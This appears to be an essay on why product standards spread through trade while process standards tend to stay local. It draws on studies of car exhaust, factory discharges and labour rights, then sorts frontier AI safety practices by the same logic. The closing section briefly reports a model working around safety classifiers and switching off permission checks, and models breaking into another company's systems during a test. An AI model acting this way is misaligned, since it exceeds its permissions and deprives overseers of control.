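# Product standards, process standards and the spread of frontier AI safety practices

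## What product and process standards are, and why trade should treat them differently

A product standard regulates the properties of what a company sells, for example by limiting a car's exhaust emissions. A process standard regulates how the company makes it, for example by limiting a steel mill's emissions. A country that limits car exhaust reduces pollution from every new car on its roads, wherever the car was made. A steel mill's smoke stays near the mill or drifts over neighbouring areas, and the exported steel carries no trace of it.

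Product and process standards can address the same hazard. A limit on pesticide residue in apples is a product standard, while a ban on spraying beside streams is a process standard, and an apple from a farm that ignores the ban may look, taste and test the same as any other. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness*, counts residue limits and taxes on the lead in fuel as product measures. The process measures he lists include limits on water pollution, duties to restore mined land, tradeable permits for sulphur emissions from power stations, and liability for hazardous waste.

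The distinction matters for trade because it is expected to affect whether a rule spreads. In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists predicted that other countries would tend to follow when a large market adopted a strict product standard, but would have much less reason to follow a strict process standard, which would tend to stay where it began. They based this prediction on what exporters stand to gain, and first made the argument in reply to people who expected open trade to weaken all regulation.

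### Trading up

Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, trace that expectation to American company law. A firm could get its charter from any state and do business in all of them, so states relaxed their chartering rules to compete for the revenue, and Delaware won. Critics of globalisation feared that countries would likewise compete for factories by relaxing their pollution or labour rules.

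The contest has the shape of a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best move leaves everybody worse off. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, works through the usual version. Two identical states each have the pollution standard that suits their citizens, say seven on a ten-point scale. One cuts its standard to attract the other's factories, the other cuts to win them back, and both finish at four. The factories have moved about, but there are no more of them than before, and the air is dirtier. (Swire takes this version from Richard Revesz, who set it up in order to reject it: Revesz thought that competition would produce laxer rules and that laxer rules would often be efficient. Swire therefore separates "strict or lax" from "desirable or undesirable", which the words "top" and "bottom" run together. A rule can spread without being a good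 one.)

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade can also push standards upwards. He called this the California effect, after a state that has often regulated ahead of the rest of the United States. When a large, rich market adopts a strict product standard, foreign firms have to change their product to keep selling there. They can then save money by making one version for everybody instead of two, so the stricter design is also sold in places where no law requires it.

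At that point the exporter's political interests change. A lax rule at home no longer saves it money, and it helps local rivals that never exported and never paid for the redesign. So the exporter has a reason to ask its own government for the strict rule, which environmental or consumer groups are usually requesting already. Political scientists call this a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and illegal distillers who both benefited from bans on alcohol. This lobbying is very important to the theory because without it, a strict market changes what exporters ship but not the law in their home countries.

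Firms inside the strict market may want the rule because it gives them an advantage over importers. They sell most of their output under it, so they can spread the cost of compliance over more units. Stewart mentions German producers who complained that Denmark's rules on recycling drink containers made it harder to compete with Danish brewers. Swire adds that a strict rule also shows legislators elsewhere that firms can comply. Once car makers meet a limit in one place, for example, they can no longer claim that it is impossible or ruinous.

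Vogel's mechanism assumes that large markets prefer strict rules, as Miles Kahler observed in comments that Vogel and Kagan report. That assumption fits environmental and consumer protection, which richer countries tend to want more of. In finance and telecommunications, the biggest market may prefer a looser rule, and that rule may well then spread.

### Why steel is different

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, gave the standard objection in the same year as Vogel's book. In a passage that Vogel and Kagan quote, he observes that steel from a furnace with high sulphur dioxide emissions is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive controls, and that the same is true of cars built by workers with and without paid sick leave. Because the goods are identical, a foreign producer can sell in the strict market without changing how it makes them, and the chain of events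 that Vogel described never starts.

The distinction also affects negotiation between governments. Scharpf (2001), in *What Have We Learned?*, argues that when national product standards differ and each country may apply its own to imports, even committed free traders want a common European standard, because every difference is a barrier to trade. They will still disagree about whose standard to adopt. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a couple who both want to spend the evening together but disagree about where, and the parties usually reach agreement. Differences between process standards block no goods at the border, so only people who value the protection itself will push for a common rule, and they will face opposition from producers in less productive countries who could not afford it.

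Stewart reaches much the same conclusion from the American side. A country with lax process standards presumably wants to keep whatever advantage they bring. A common process standard is also harder to police than a common product standard, because inspectors have to visit foreign plants to check a process but can test a product at the port or in the shop.

Swire illustrates the problem with California and Nevada. Suppose that Nevada lets its factories pollute and California objects. California could ban Nevada's goods, or put a tariff on them equal to what Nevada's factories save by polluting. It would then need to measure pollution in Nevada, probably with Nevada's permission. Californian manufacturers would lobby for a tariff higher than the real difference in costs. Courts would probably strike the measure down, because the American constitution and world trade rules both limited this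 sort of discrimination when Swire wrote. How far trade law permits import rules based on how goods are produced has long been disputed.

From this, Swire lists the areas of environmental law that Vogel's model leaves out, which make up most of the field. They are pollution of air, water and ground by factories and other stationary sources, quality standards for air, rivers and groundwater, and all protection of natural resources. Other jurisdictions can kill dolphins, cut down rain forests or drain wetlands with no sign of a California effect. Swire also sees limits to the model for product standards. A strict product standard achieves little in a small state such as Delaware if residents can shop across the border, and if California alone had required double hulls on oil tankers, shippers might have landed their oil in another state.

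Swire may go slightly too far here. Vogel and Kagan point out that the Baptist-and-bootlegger half of the theory can also apply to process standards. A company that already runs clean plants in a strict state would like its competitors in lax states to bear the same costs, and American firms in that position have often pressed for nationwide pollution limits. Vogel and Kagan leave open whether this outweighs the ordinary business interest in weaker rules.

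### A worked example

A hypothetical car maker illustrates how the two cases differ. It sells 400,000 cars a year in a market with a strict exhaust limit and 600,000 in markets with lax limits. Meeting the strict limit adds $200 to the cost of each car. Running a second product line, with its own tooling, approvals and stock, would cost $150 million a year. Buyers in the lax markets won't pay extra for cleaner exhaust.

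The firm has to spend $80 million on the cars for the strict market whatever it does, provided that it wants to stay there. Its choice concerns the other 600,000. Cleaning them up costs 600,000 × $200 = $120 million, which is less than the $150 million for a second line, so it builds one clean car for everybody. In general, if *c* is the extra cost per unit, *Q* the firm's sales in lax markets and *F* the yearly cost of a second line, the firm complies everywhere when

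*c* × *Q* < *F*.

With these figures, the break-even point is $250 a car. If the strict limit cost $300 a car, meeting it in the lax markets would cost $180 million, so the firm would make two versions. It would also make two versions at $200 a car if its lax-market sales grew to a million. Stewart notes that both choices cost the firm money, because it either pays for cleaner cars that its customers abroad did not ask for or gives up economies of scale.

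The firm might have a rival in its home country, one of the lax ones, that sells 300,000 cars there and exports none. If the home government copies the strict limit, the rival has to pay $60 million a year to comply, while the exporter pays nothing more because its cars already do. The exporter therefore has a strong reason to lobby for the strict limit at home.

Suppose a foreign steel company has six furnaces, each making half a million tonnes a year, and sells the output of one of them to a country that has just limited emissions from its own furnaces. Filters would cost the company $30 a tonne, or $90 million a year for all six furnaces. Without a border measure (a ban, charge or condition on imports), the company can keep selling there as before. Filters would gain it no market access, so it doesn't install them.

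The mill inside the strict country has no such freedom. It makes 2 million tonnes, so the rule costs it $60 million a year. According to Swire, firms relocate when moving costs less than the compliance costs they would save. If replacing the mill with one abroad would cost $90 million a year in finance, freight and closure costs, the company stays and complies. If the rule cost more than $45 a tonne, the company would leave, or could at least credibly threaten to.

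A border measure changes the foreign company's sums, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Say it earns $80 a tonne on the half-million tonnes it sells in the strict country, $40 million in all. Filters on one furnace cost $15 million. It fits them to that furnace, sends the clean furnace's steel to the strict country and runs the other five as before. The car maker cleaned up its whole output because a second line was expensive. The steelmaker already has six separate furnaces and saves nothing by treating them alike. So process standards can lack two things that Vogel's mechanism needs, the threat of exclusion and the saving from uniformity, and a border measure supplies only the threat. (This depends on the process. A firm cannot easily have a safety culture in one building and none in the next.)

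### Staying local and racing down

It is easy to slide from "process standards do not spread" to "process standards collapse", but the two are separate predictions. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, set them apart by adding the trade regime to the type of standard. In one regime, countries may keep out imports on environmental grounds. In the other, mutual recognition, each country has to admit goods that are lawful where they were made. Their predictions look like this:

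| Trade regime | Product standards | Process standards | Standards irrelevant to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental trade barriers permitted | Race to the top or to the bottom | No race; different standards coexist | No race; different standards coexist |
| Mutual recognition | Race to the bottom | Race to the bottom | No race; different standards coexist |

Under mutual recognition, even product standards come under pressure, because a country can no longer use access to its market as leverage. Its own firms have to meet the strict rule while importers sell to the same customers without meeting it. Where trade barriers are lawful, product standards could become stricter or looser, depending on factors such as the size of the strict market and how far it can keep other goods out. Differing process standards coexist under those conditions. Holzinger and Sommerer reason that a country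 that can close off its market exposes its industry less to laxer competitors. The steelmaker with one clean furnace suggests another reason for coexistence, since exporters can satisfy the strict country without their own government changing any law.

It is harder to say which row describes process standards in practice. Stewart, writing in 1993, thought that import restrictions based on foreign process standards were probably illegal. If so, a country with strict process standards has to accept something close to mutual recognition, and the more pessimistic prediction applies. Stewart adds that even a lawful barrier would protect a firm only in its home market.

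The whole table also assumes that environmental rules cost enough to affect where firms invest, and that firms do not seek out clean surroundings as an input to production. If either assumption fails, Holzinger and Sommerer expect races to the top for every type of standard under every regime. This is a large exception. Vogel himself, in later work that they cite, argued that in all but a handful of industries compliance had cost too little to force rich countries to choose between competitiveness and the environment.

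Standards may also neither fall nor rise, a possibility the table doesn't include. Scharpf (1997), in *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*, argues that a rich country has little to fear from poorer competitors, because its higher productivity offsets the cost of its stricter rules. It has more to fear from countries that are about as productive as it is. Standards among these countries can stall even if none of them lowers its own, because opponents of any proposal to go further alone can cite the loss of competitiveness, an objection that Scharpf describes as practically unbeatable. This would look like stability from outside, and it would be very hard to measure because the evidence consists of laws that were never passed.

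Governments can also race to the bottom by weakening enforcement without changing the law. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, report such competition in 35 years of American states' enforcement of federal mining and air pollution rules, so the predicted race has some empirical support.

### Firms that cannot leave

The steel example depended heavily on the threat to relocate, which is only as credible as the firm's ability to carry it out. Murphy (2005), in *Interjurisdictional Competition and Regulatory Advantage*, includes this ability in the theory. He agrees that rules on production tend to become laxer and rules on market access stricter, but he also considers how specific a firm's assets are, meaning how much of their value depends on staying in their present place or use.

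Where assets are easy to move, he expects governments to compete by offering laxer rules. Ships are the clearest case. Vogel and Kagan summarise his earlier study of shipping registers, in which owners left the registers of rich countries for those of poorer ones with weaker safety, labour and environmental rules. The rich countries kept their standards, but these applied to fewer ships. A process standard can therefore stay unchanged in the country that set it, without spreading, while covering less and less of the industry.

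A firm whose assets tie it to one country cannot make that threat, and Murphy expects national differences to persist in such cases. A firm with immovable assets in many countries has to follow all their rules at once, so it would like them to converge, which would cut its transaction costs. Industrial structure also matters, because a few dominant producers can organise more easily than many small ones, and they will push for whichever rules, on process or on market access, give them an advantage. Murphy says these propositions are necessary for understanding the general pattern but do not fully explain individual cases.

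### What trading up needs, and what else can carry a rule

Vogel and Kagan draw four conditions for a California effect from this literature. First, the rule should be a product standard. Second, the strict country's market should be large relative to that of the country under pressure. Third, changing the rule should cost little compared with the market access at stake. Fourth, the main export market of the country under pressure should be significantly stricter than the country itself. George Hoberg and colleagues made this last point about Canada, which is lucky to sell most of its exports to a neighbour with fairly strict rules. If Mexico bought 80% of those exports instead of the 3% it was buying when they wrote, the pressure on Canadian standards would be quite different.

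The conditions make the effect more likely but don't determine the outcome in any one case. The European Community threatened to ban furs from countries that allowed leg-hold traps, a process standard backed by a border measure. Canada and the United States both adjusted their trapping rules, Canada more than the United States. The Community's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle did not change American policy, although it closed an important export market. Sebastian Princen, who studied both disputes, attributed the contrast partly to cost, because giving up hormones would have been more expensive for the United States than adjusting its rules on traps.

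Rules can also spread by means other than market pressure. Vogel and Kagan name several, and say explicitly that these can spread process standards too.

International institutions are the most formal of them. A treaty or a body such as the European Union can require a process standard that no exporter would have adopted for the sake of sales. According to a model by Beth Simmons that Vogel and Kagan summarise, powerful countries seek such requirements when lax rules elsewhere hurt them. Her example is money laundering. Other jurisdictions gain nothing by copying the strict controls of the big financial centres, but their laxity undermines those controls, so the centres press for common rules through international bodies. She expects the difference in rules to last when laxity abroad does not harm the strict country. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted chemicals harmful to the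 ozone layer, also had commercial support because the dominant producers hoped to sell the substitutes.

But institutions are better at spreading written standards than at changing practice. In the same volume, Diahanna Post describes how Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wrote the EU's environmental standards into law as candidates for membership, while a wide gap remained between those laws and what factories did. Christopher Carr and Harry Scheiber found that one fisheries treaty after another failed at enforcement.

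The informal channels are demonstration, uniform practice inside multinational companies, and pressure groups. Demonstration should work about as well for a furnace filter as for a catalytic converter, since a working filter anywhere is evidence that filters work. Uniform practice depends on a company finding it simpler to run all its plants the same way, or thinking that doing so protects its reputation. Pressure groups can find out how a firm makes its goods and tell its customers, who can't learn this from the product itself. In research cited by Vogel and Kagan, David Sonnenfeld credits social movements based mainly in northern Europe with a critical part in changing production methods at pulp and paper mills in Southeast Asia.

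Corporations' practice is not reliably uniform across countries. A Tufts University study found that in many cases American corporations' plants in developing countries protected the environment less well than their plants at home, partly because they lacked local infrastructure and experienced staff. Other research found overseas plants that used more innovative measures than comparable American ones. These channels work, but unevenly, and they depend much more than Vogel's mechanism does on the continued commitment of somebody, such as a manager, a campaigner or a treaty secretariat.

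The same questions now arise for artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. They have also made commitments about protecting their models from theft and about their own governance. If these practices are properties of the model that a customer receives, a large strict market might spread them as California spread cleaner cars. If they are part of how a developer makes and handles the model, the theory predicts that they will stay with the companies and countries that adopt them, unless something other than market access spreads them. It is also uncertain whether the theory holds for these practices at all.

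## Car exhaust, factory discharges and labour rights as tests of the theory

If the theory is right, limits on car exhaust should have tightened in one country after another, while limits on factory discharges into rivers should have continued to differ between countries or loosened. Holzinger and Sommerer checked this against the laws of 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. Their sample includes fourteen of the fifteen countries in the EU before its eastern enlargement, plus Switzerland, Norway, five countries in eastern Europe, the United States, Mexico and Japan.

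Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a race to the bottom indirectly, in where factories moved or how clean the air was. Holzinger and Sommerer looked at the laws themselves. They picked 17 limits that the law states as a number, so that any change is either a tightening or a loosening, and they counted a country's first limit of a given kind as a tightening. Of the 918 changes they found, 865 were upward. Adding up their counts by group gives this picture:

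| Group | Limits | Changes | Changes per limit | Upward | Limits harmonised by the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product standards (car exhaust, fuel content, lorry noise) | 6 | 569 | 95 | 97% | 6 |
| Process standards, all | 8 | 253 | 32 | 91% | 3 |
| – emissions from large combustion plants | 3 | 120 | 40 | 99% | 3 |
| – industrial discharges into water | 5 | 133 | 27 | 83% | 0 |
| Irrelevant to trade (motorway noise, recycling targets) | 3 | 96 | 32 | 90% | 1 |

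Process standards rose too, so there was no race to the bottom, at least in the statute books, but they changed only a third as often as product standards. The bottom row covers motorway noise and recycling targets, which have no bearing on trade, and these changed just as often as process standards. On this measure, process standards followed the same pattern as rules unrelated to trade, roughly as Scharpf and Swire would have expected.

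The count for product standards is somewhat inflated, though. The EU had harmonised every product standard in the set, and a single directive on car exhaust can enter the data as a dozen or more changes, one for each member state that has to amend its law. Part of the gap between product and process standards may therefore be due to EU regulation rather than the type of standard. The process limits also suggest this. Limits for combustion plants, which the EU harmonised, changed more often than those for water discharges, which it didn't, and almost never fell. But the combustion limits still changed less than half as often as the product standards.

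The 53 downward moves were mostly harmless. Sixteen of the 19 for product standards concern nitrogen oxides from cars, and they came from a change in test procedures that raised the numerical limits without making them less strict. Of the 24 for process standards, 23 concern water discharges, which Holzinger and Sommerer trace largely to Mexico and eastern Europe. Most eastern European countries had kept extremely strict limits in some areas for the sake of their reputation but did not apply them, and in the 1990s they replaced them with realistic ones. Limits that are not applied can be loosened or tightened without changing what factories discharge, so a count of legal changes does not show which ones affected pollution.

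### What went with stricter process rules

Holzinger and Sommerer then looked for what the upward moves had in common by running regressions on their number in each country and year, using a model suited to counts. Their measures of competition were openness to trade (exports plus imports relative to the size of the economy), foreign direct investment, and an index of freedom from tariffs, other trade barriers and capital controls. They also included EU membership, accession to 35 international environmental regimes and organisations, and domestic conditions such as income, energy use and the presence of a national Greenpeace office.

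Openness to trade explains neither product nor process standards, and nor does foreign investment. Freedom of trade does go with upward moves in product standards and shows no clear link with process standards. Whether the product result survives the controls depends on which part of the article one reads. According to the text, the coefficient becomes insignificant once the controls enter. In the table it drops from 0.177 to 0.133, with a standard error of 0.073, and remains significant at the 10% level. (The sentence in the text follows one about the years before 1990. For those years the table agrees with it, so it may have been meant more narrowly than it reads.)

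Even going by the table, these regressions are weak evidence that trade affects the two types of standard differently. With the controls included, the freedom-of-trade coefficient is larger for process standards, at 0.211, but its standard error is 0.139, so the true value could easily be zero, and the data don't show that the two coefficients differ. The problem is clearer with EU membership, where the coefficients are 0.304 for product standards and 0.305 for process standards, but only the first is marked as statistically significant. Process limits changed less often, so there was less to estimate from.

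Two variables do stand out for process standards: accession to international institutions and the presence of a Greenpeace office, which Holzinger and Sommerer use as a measure of the environmental movement. These correspond to two of the channels that Vogel and Kagan thought could spread a process rule without market pressure. The results call for some caution because the process regression as a whole narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level, and a country that joins many environmental treaties and hosts a Greenpeace office probably cares about pollution in other ways too.

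Strict process rules impose costs on some firms. Among the studies that Holzinger and Sommerer review, Greenstone found that between 1972 and 1987, American counties under tighter Clean Air Act controls lost jobs, capital and output in polluting industries relative to other counties. Levinson found no systematic effect of strict rules on where manufacturers put their plants. None of the reviewed studies that found a cost established that governments had systematically relaxed their laws in response.

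Holzinger and Sommerer's explanation is that governments and firms that expected competition sought EU-wide rules instead. For industry, a common process standard works rather like a cartel. Firms agree not to undercut each other on pollution, and because the agreement is law, no firm can quietly break it. Their best example of a firm seeking such a rule concerns a product standard rather than a process standard. A large German car company proposed compulsory catalytic converters to the German environment minister, on condition that the rule applied throughout the EU.

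Process limits had also begun to spread before the EU adopted its directive on large combustion plants in 1988. Five of the 24 countries limited nitrogen oxides from such plants in 1983, and twelve did by 1987. For sulphur dioxide, the number rose from nine to fourteen. Some governments may have been preparing for a directive already under negotiation, since EU decisions could take five years. Otherwise, the limits were spreading even though no common law required them and no exporter needed them.

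### How ambitious the EU's process rules were

Counting upward moves shows their direction but not their size. In work from 2000, summarised by Vogel and Kagan, Jonathan Golub examined how demanding the EU's common rules were. On car emissions and energy efficiency, countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had product rules that made it hard for others to sell there, and the EU responded by harmonising at close to their level. These countries had no such leverage over how goods were produced, and EU process standards tended towards the lowest common denominator, often writing into EU law what most member states already required.

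This is compatible with Holzinger and Sommerer's figures. By 1987, the year before the directive, seven of the eleven member states in their sample already limited sulphur dioxide from large plants. A common rule at the majority's level would have required the other four to act, and each would have counted as an upward move. Germany and its allies would have gained nothing new, since the standard that spread was weaker than the strictest national version.

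Golub's list of minimal bargains only partly fits the argument, however. Alongside rules on large industrial plants, mercury in water and waste disposal, it includes product rules on detergents and the content of gas and fuel oil. Holzinger and Sommerer class the sulphur content of gas oil as a product standard. So product standards were not always ambitious. Voting rules may also have mattered. *The path to EU environmental policy* (Golub, 1997) studied Community environmental law from 1972 to 1987, when decisions needed unanimity. Any government could then block a proposal, which pulls every kind of rule towards what the most reluctant member will accept, unless greener members can penalise it for refusing.

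### Who buys the cars

Perkins and Neumayer (2010) point out in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* that openness to trade is a poor test of the California effect. A country may trade a great deal but sell mostly to places with lax rules, so a measure that combines all export markets can miss the effect. The type of export or investment also matters, since foreign investment in shops is unlikely to change a country's exhaust limits. Holzinger and Sommerer's failure to find an effect of openness is therefore weak evidence against Vogel.

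Perkins and Neumayer built a better measure for developing countries. They counted only exports of cars and car parts, weighted by how strict the exhaust limits were in the countries that bought them. These limits begin with the American and European standards that came into force in 1987 and 1992, which required three-way catalytic converters on petrol cars and sometimes extensive changes to the engine. Countries that exported more cars and parts to strict markets tended to have stricter limits at home. Foreign investment in a country's car industry also made strict limits more likely, although Perkins and Neumayer could not tell from the data which investors came from strict countries. Franckx, who reviewed research on car emission standards, considers the evidence on exports relatively strong.

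The study examines cars because conditions in that industry are about as favourable to trading up as possible. The result shows that Vogel's mechanism works outside rich countries under these conditions. The data include no process standards, so the study can't show that the mechanism fails for them.

In earlier work, Lovely and Popp found that developing countries more open to trade adopted process standards for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides sooner. Tewari and Pillai described a case in which a foreign product rule changed production directly. Germany, the leading buyer of Indian leather goods, restricted certain chemicals, and India then banned their import and manufacture. A product rule can apparently spread a process standard to other countries when the process leaves a testable residue in the product.

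### Labour rights in 90 developing countries

Labour rights are about as pure a process standard as one could find, since inspecting a shirt does not reveal whether the people who sewed it were free to join a union. They also provide the main evidence against the claim that process standards stay local. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 and asked whether their labour rights came to resemble those of the countries that bought their exports.

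Greenhill and colleagues focused on the collective rights to organise, bargain and strike. Their scores draw on reports by the US State Department, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and an international confederation of trade unions, coded for 37 types of violation, with graver ones given more weight. They scored law and practice separately. The law score covers matters such as whether some workers are barred from joining a union, and the practice score covers matters such as whether employers dismiss union members or an organiser has been murdered. Higher scores mean better protection, up to 28.5 for law and 27.5 for practice.

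For each exporting country *i* they then calculated the average score of its customers *j*, weighted by what each one bought:

trade context of *i* = Σ (rights score of *j* × exports from *i* to *j*) ÷ total exports of *i*.

A country that sends half its exports to a customer scoring 26 and half to one scoring 20 has a trade context of 23. The regressions relate this figure to the exporter's own score one, two and three years later. They control for its previous score, income, population, democracy, civil war, total trade, foreign investment and membership of trade agreements with human rights clauses.

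The link is clear for law. The coefficient is 0.200 after one year, 0.242 after two and 0.294 after three, so if the customers' average rises by one point, the exporter's law score is about 0.3 points higher three years later. As with cars, whom a country sells to matters, while total trade and foreign investment have no significant effect.

Greenhill and colleagues consider this a high degree of sensitivity because law scores have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, but that seems generous. The average among an exporter's customers would have to rise by nearly eight points to shift the exporter's score by one standard deviation. In the seven randomly chosen countries for which the researchers print figures, that average ranged only from 22.0 to 27.4 in 2002. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which sold mostly to Belgium, had the highest average but the weakest labour law of the seven.

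The link is weaker for labour practice. The coefficients after one and two years are 0.075 and 0.073, neither distinguishable from zero. The coefficient after three years is 0.133 and just significant, but that result disappears when Greenhill and colleagues control either for shocks common to all countries in a given year or for ties of language, religion and colonial history and membership of international organisations. The result for labour law holds under both checks. Similarly, countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions tended to have better labour laws, but there was no detectable difference in how employers and officials treated unions.

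The causation could run backwards if buyers in countries that protect labour rights simply choose suppliers that already respect them. To test this, Greenhill and colleagues replaced actual exports with exports predicted from distance, wealth, shared borders, colonial history and similar factors, none of which labour rights could have caused. The results barely changed, which makes reverse causation less likely.

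Most of the variation in the data is between countries, with much less within a country over time. The study acknowledges this weakness in a footnote, and it affects similar comparisons more generally. When the analysis covered only changes within countries, the trade effect was significant only if income and population were left out. The data are therefore quite strong evidence that countries whose customers have protective labour laws have more protective laws themselves, but weaker evidence that a country's laws improve when its customers change.

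The coefficient also doesn't show whether exporters rose towards strict customers or sank towards lax ones, since it would be positive in both cases. Average labour rights fell slightly over the period in both rich and developing countries, and a fair number of exporters sold to customers with weaker protection than their own. Greenhill and colleagues still interpret the result for law as mainly upward pressure, arguing that governments rarely repeal labour rights to match a customer. They think a government under competitive pressure is more likely to leave its laws in place and stop enforcing them.

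### How a labour law could follow trade

Vogel's mechanism can't explain this, because no customs officer turns the shirt away. Greenhill and colleagues propose that the pressure runs down supply chains. Campaigners, shareholders and consumers in rich countries hold a brand responsible for its suppliers, and the brand passes the demand on. Nike is their main example. It had fewer than 25,000 employees of its own when they wrote, but more than 700 supplier factories in 47 countries, with about 700,000 workers. After a campaign against it in the 1990s it began to audit those factories. (Retailers can also reward factories that comply, with consequences that depend on how they buy.)

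That explains changes in factories, but the strong result is for national law, which two other details in the article help explain. Nike required factories supplying materials to its subcontractors to be in one of about 50 approved countries. A list like that gives governments a reason to care about being on it, since exclusion may take business even from firms that treat their workers well. Greenhill and colleagues also observe that labour law is in some ways closer to a product standard, because an activist or a purchasing manager can read a statute without visiting a factory. Labour practices have to be checked on site, where the supplier knows far more than the visitor.

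Governments applied similar pressure. From 1984 the United States made tariff preferences for developing countries depend partly on workers' rights. By 2000 it had carried out about 100 reviews covering 42 countries and suspended the preferences of 13. Countries under review had an incentive to pass labour laws, because reviewers could read them.

The regressions use each country's total exports, so they do not test any of these channels. If the pressure works through brands, the effect should be strong for trainers and weak for unbranded goods, but Greenhill and colleagues leave that comparison to future research. They did check whether the effect was stronger in countries with more international campaign groups, and it was not.

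### When the customer is China

Greenhill and colleagues warned that the pressure could reverse if buyers with weak labour rights became more important to world trade. *The Shanghai Effect* (Adolph, Quince and Prakash, 2017) examined this possibility in Africa. Its data cover 49 countries from 1985 to 2010, according to *African Exports to China and Labor Rights* (Shinn, 2017). African countries' labour standards again reflected those of their customers, and rising exports to China lowered them slightly on average. The effect was much larger where China had replaced buyers with high standards, such as the EU. Shinn mentions Mauritania and the Congo, whose exports to China had risen sharply, as places where the harm was substantial.

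A stylised example from a conference presentation by Adolph and colleagues helps to explain why the average effect is small. An African country sells four units to a buyer with a score of 27.5, and two units each to buyers with scores of 24, 15 (China) and 10. Its trade context, the average of these scores weighted by exports, is 20.8. If it sells one more unit to China and changes nothing else, its trade context falls to 20.3. With Greenhill and colleagues' three-year coefficient for practice, 0.133, that half-point fall would lower the exporter's own practice score by less than a tenth of a point.

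The outcome depends on which buyer China displaces. If the extra unit came out of sales to the strictest buyer, the trade context would drop to about 19.6. If it came out of sales to the laxest buyer, the trade context would rise to 21.3, and trade with China would push standards up.

This study comes closest to replicating the 2009 result, and it concerns practice, where that result was weakest. It isn't independent, because Aseem Prakash worked on both studies and both compare exporters with their customers. But it provides evidence for the half of the argument that Greenhill and colleagues supported only by reasoning, that if customers can transmit a process standard at all, they can transmit a low one.

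### What "process standards stay local" can fairly claim

The phrase is wrong as a statement about law. European countries tightened their limits on power stations and factory discharges for 35 years, and developing countries' labour laws resemble those of the countries they sell to. A weaker claim does hold up: access to a strict market gives a producer no reason of its own to adopt that market's process rules. When such rules spread, someone else, such as a treaty body, a campaign or a large buyer, has supplied the reason. This would explain why process limits changed a third as often as product limits in Holzinger and Sommerer's data, and why the EU's common process limits often required little of the countries that were already strict.

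The claim is stronger for conduct than for law. California tests the cars themselves, so an exporter can't satisfy it by pointing to a statute. But a government can often quiet foreign critics of its labour record by passing a law, and the evidence from 90 countries suggests that much of what spread was legislation of this kind. Research that counts laws will therefore tend to overstate how far a process standard has spread. Checking whether practice changed requires data on conditions inside factories, which most of these datasets don't include.

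## Which frontier AI safety practices belong to the product and which to its production

Writers on trade could usually distinguish product standards from process standards easily, because a catalytic converter is part of a car but a furnace filter is not part of the steel. Frontier AI safety practices are harder to sort because a developer may train, test, use and sell a model within the same few months, and often keeps running it after customers have started paying for it. Three tests help, although they sometimes give different results.

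### Three tests

The detection test is whether a customer, or an inspector with a customer's access, could find the practice in what the customer receives. It follows from Scharpf's remark that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one. If nobody can find the practice in the product, a developer can leave it out and still sell. (Trade law has its own version of this test.)

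Under the harm test, a practice belongs to the product if it guards against harm from customers' use of the model, like car exhaust, and to its production if it guards against harm from making the model, like a mill's smoke. The distinction affects who will ask for a rule, because a country that only buys models has a more obvious stake in how its residents use them than in what happens on the developer's computers.

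The market test is whether the developer can apply the practice to some customers or countries but not others, and what that would cost. A practice it can set separately for each customer looks like a feature of the product, while one it must adopt for everybody or nobody looks like part of production. This is the least reliable test for sorting practices, since the steelmaker in the earlier example could put filters on just one of six furnaces, even though filters are part of production. But whether a practice can be applied selectively strongly affects whether a rule in one country changes anything in another.

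Removing texts on dangerous viruses from a model's training data belongs to the product under the harm test, because the danger is that a customer will misuse the model. It belongs to production under the market test, because the developer trains the model once and sells it everywhere. The detection test is inconclusive, since the gap in the model's knowledge may or may not be detectable.

### The practices and where they fall

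Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. Misuse filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the filter for hacking requests on Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's most capable models. A probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and passes anything related to hacking to a second AI model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether the filter blocks the conversation.

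A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, safeguards and test results. Before release, dangerous-capability tests check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as by building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Data filtering removes material from a model's training text.

Weight security protects a model's trained parameters, or weights, from theft. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI announced stronger encryption, restricted network access and isolated testing environments. Controls on internal deployment limit and monitor what a model does inside the company, for instance when it writes the company's code. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally, Anthropic found the model underlying Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers or launching helper programs with permission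 checks switched off.

A commitment to pause is a promise to stop training or delay a release when safeguards fall short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems during a test. It held one large training run back until 28 August.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator or the public when a model has caused harm or nearly done so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, supports it because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm. The report also supports legal protection for whistleblowers, employees who disclose dangerous practices, because it can reveal information that developers choose not to publish. Board arrangements determine who in a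 company can overrule its managers on safety, such as a committee that must approve each release.

| Practice | Can a customer detect it? | Where does the harm arise? | Can it differ by customer or country? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Yes, by trying forbidden requests | Use | Yes, cheaply | Product |
| Refusal training | Yes, in the same way | Mostly use | Yes, with a separately trained version | Product |
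| System cards | The document, but not its accuracy | Mostly use | Hardly, once it is online | Mixed |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Not the test, but perhaps the capability | Mostly use | Not usefully, since one result covers every market | Mixed |
| Data filtering | Sometimes | Mostly use | Only with another training run | Mixed |
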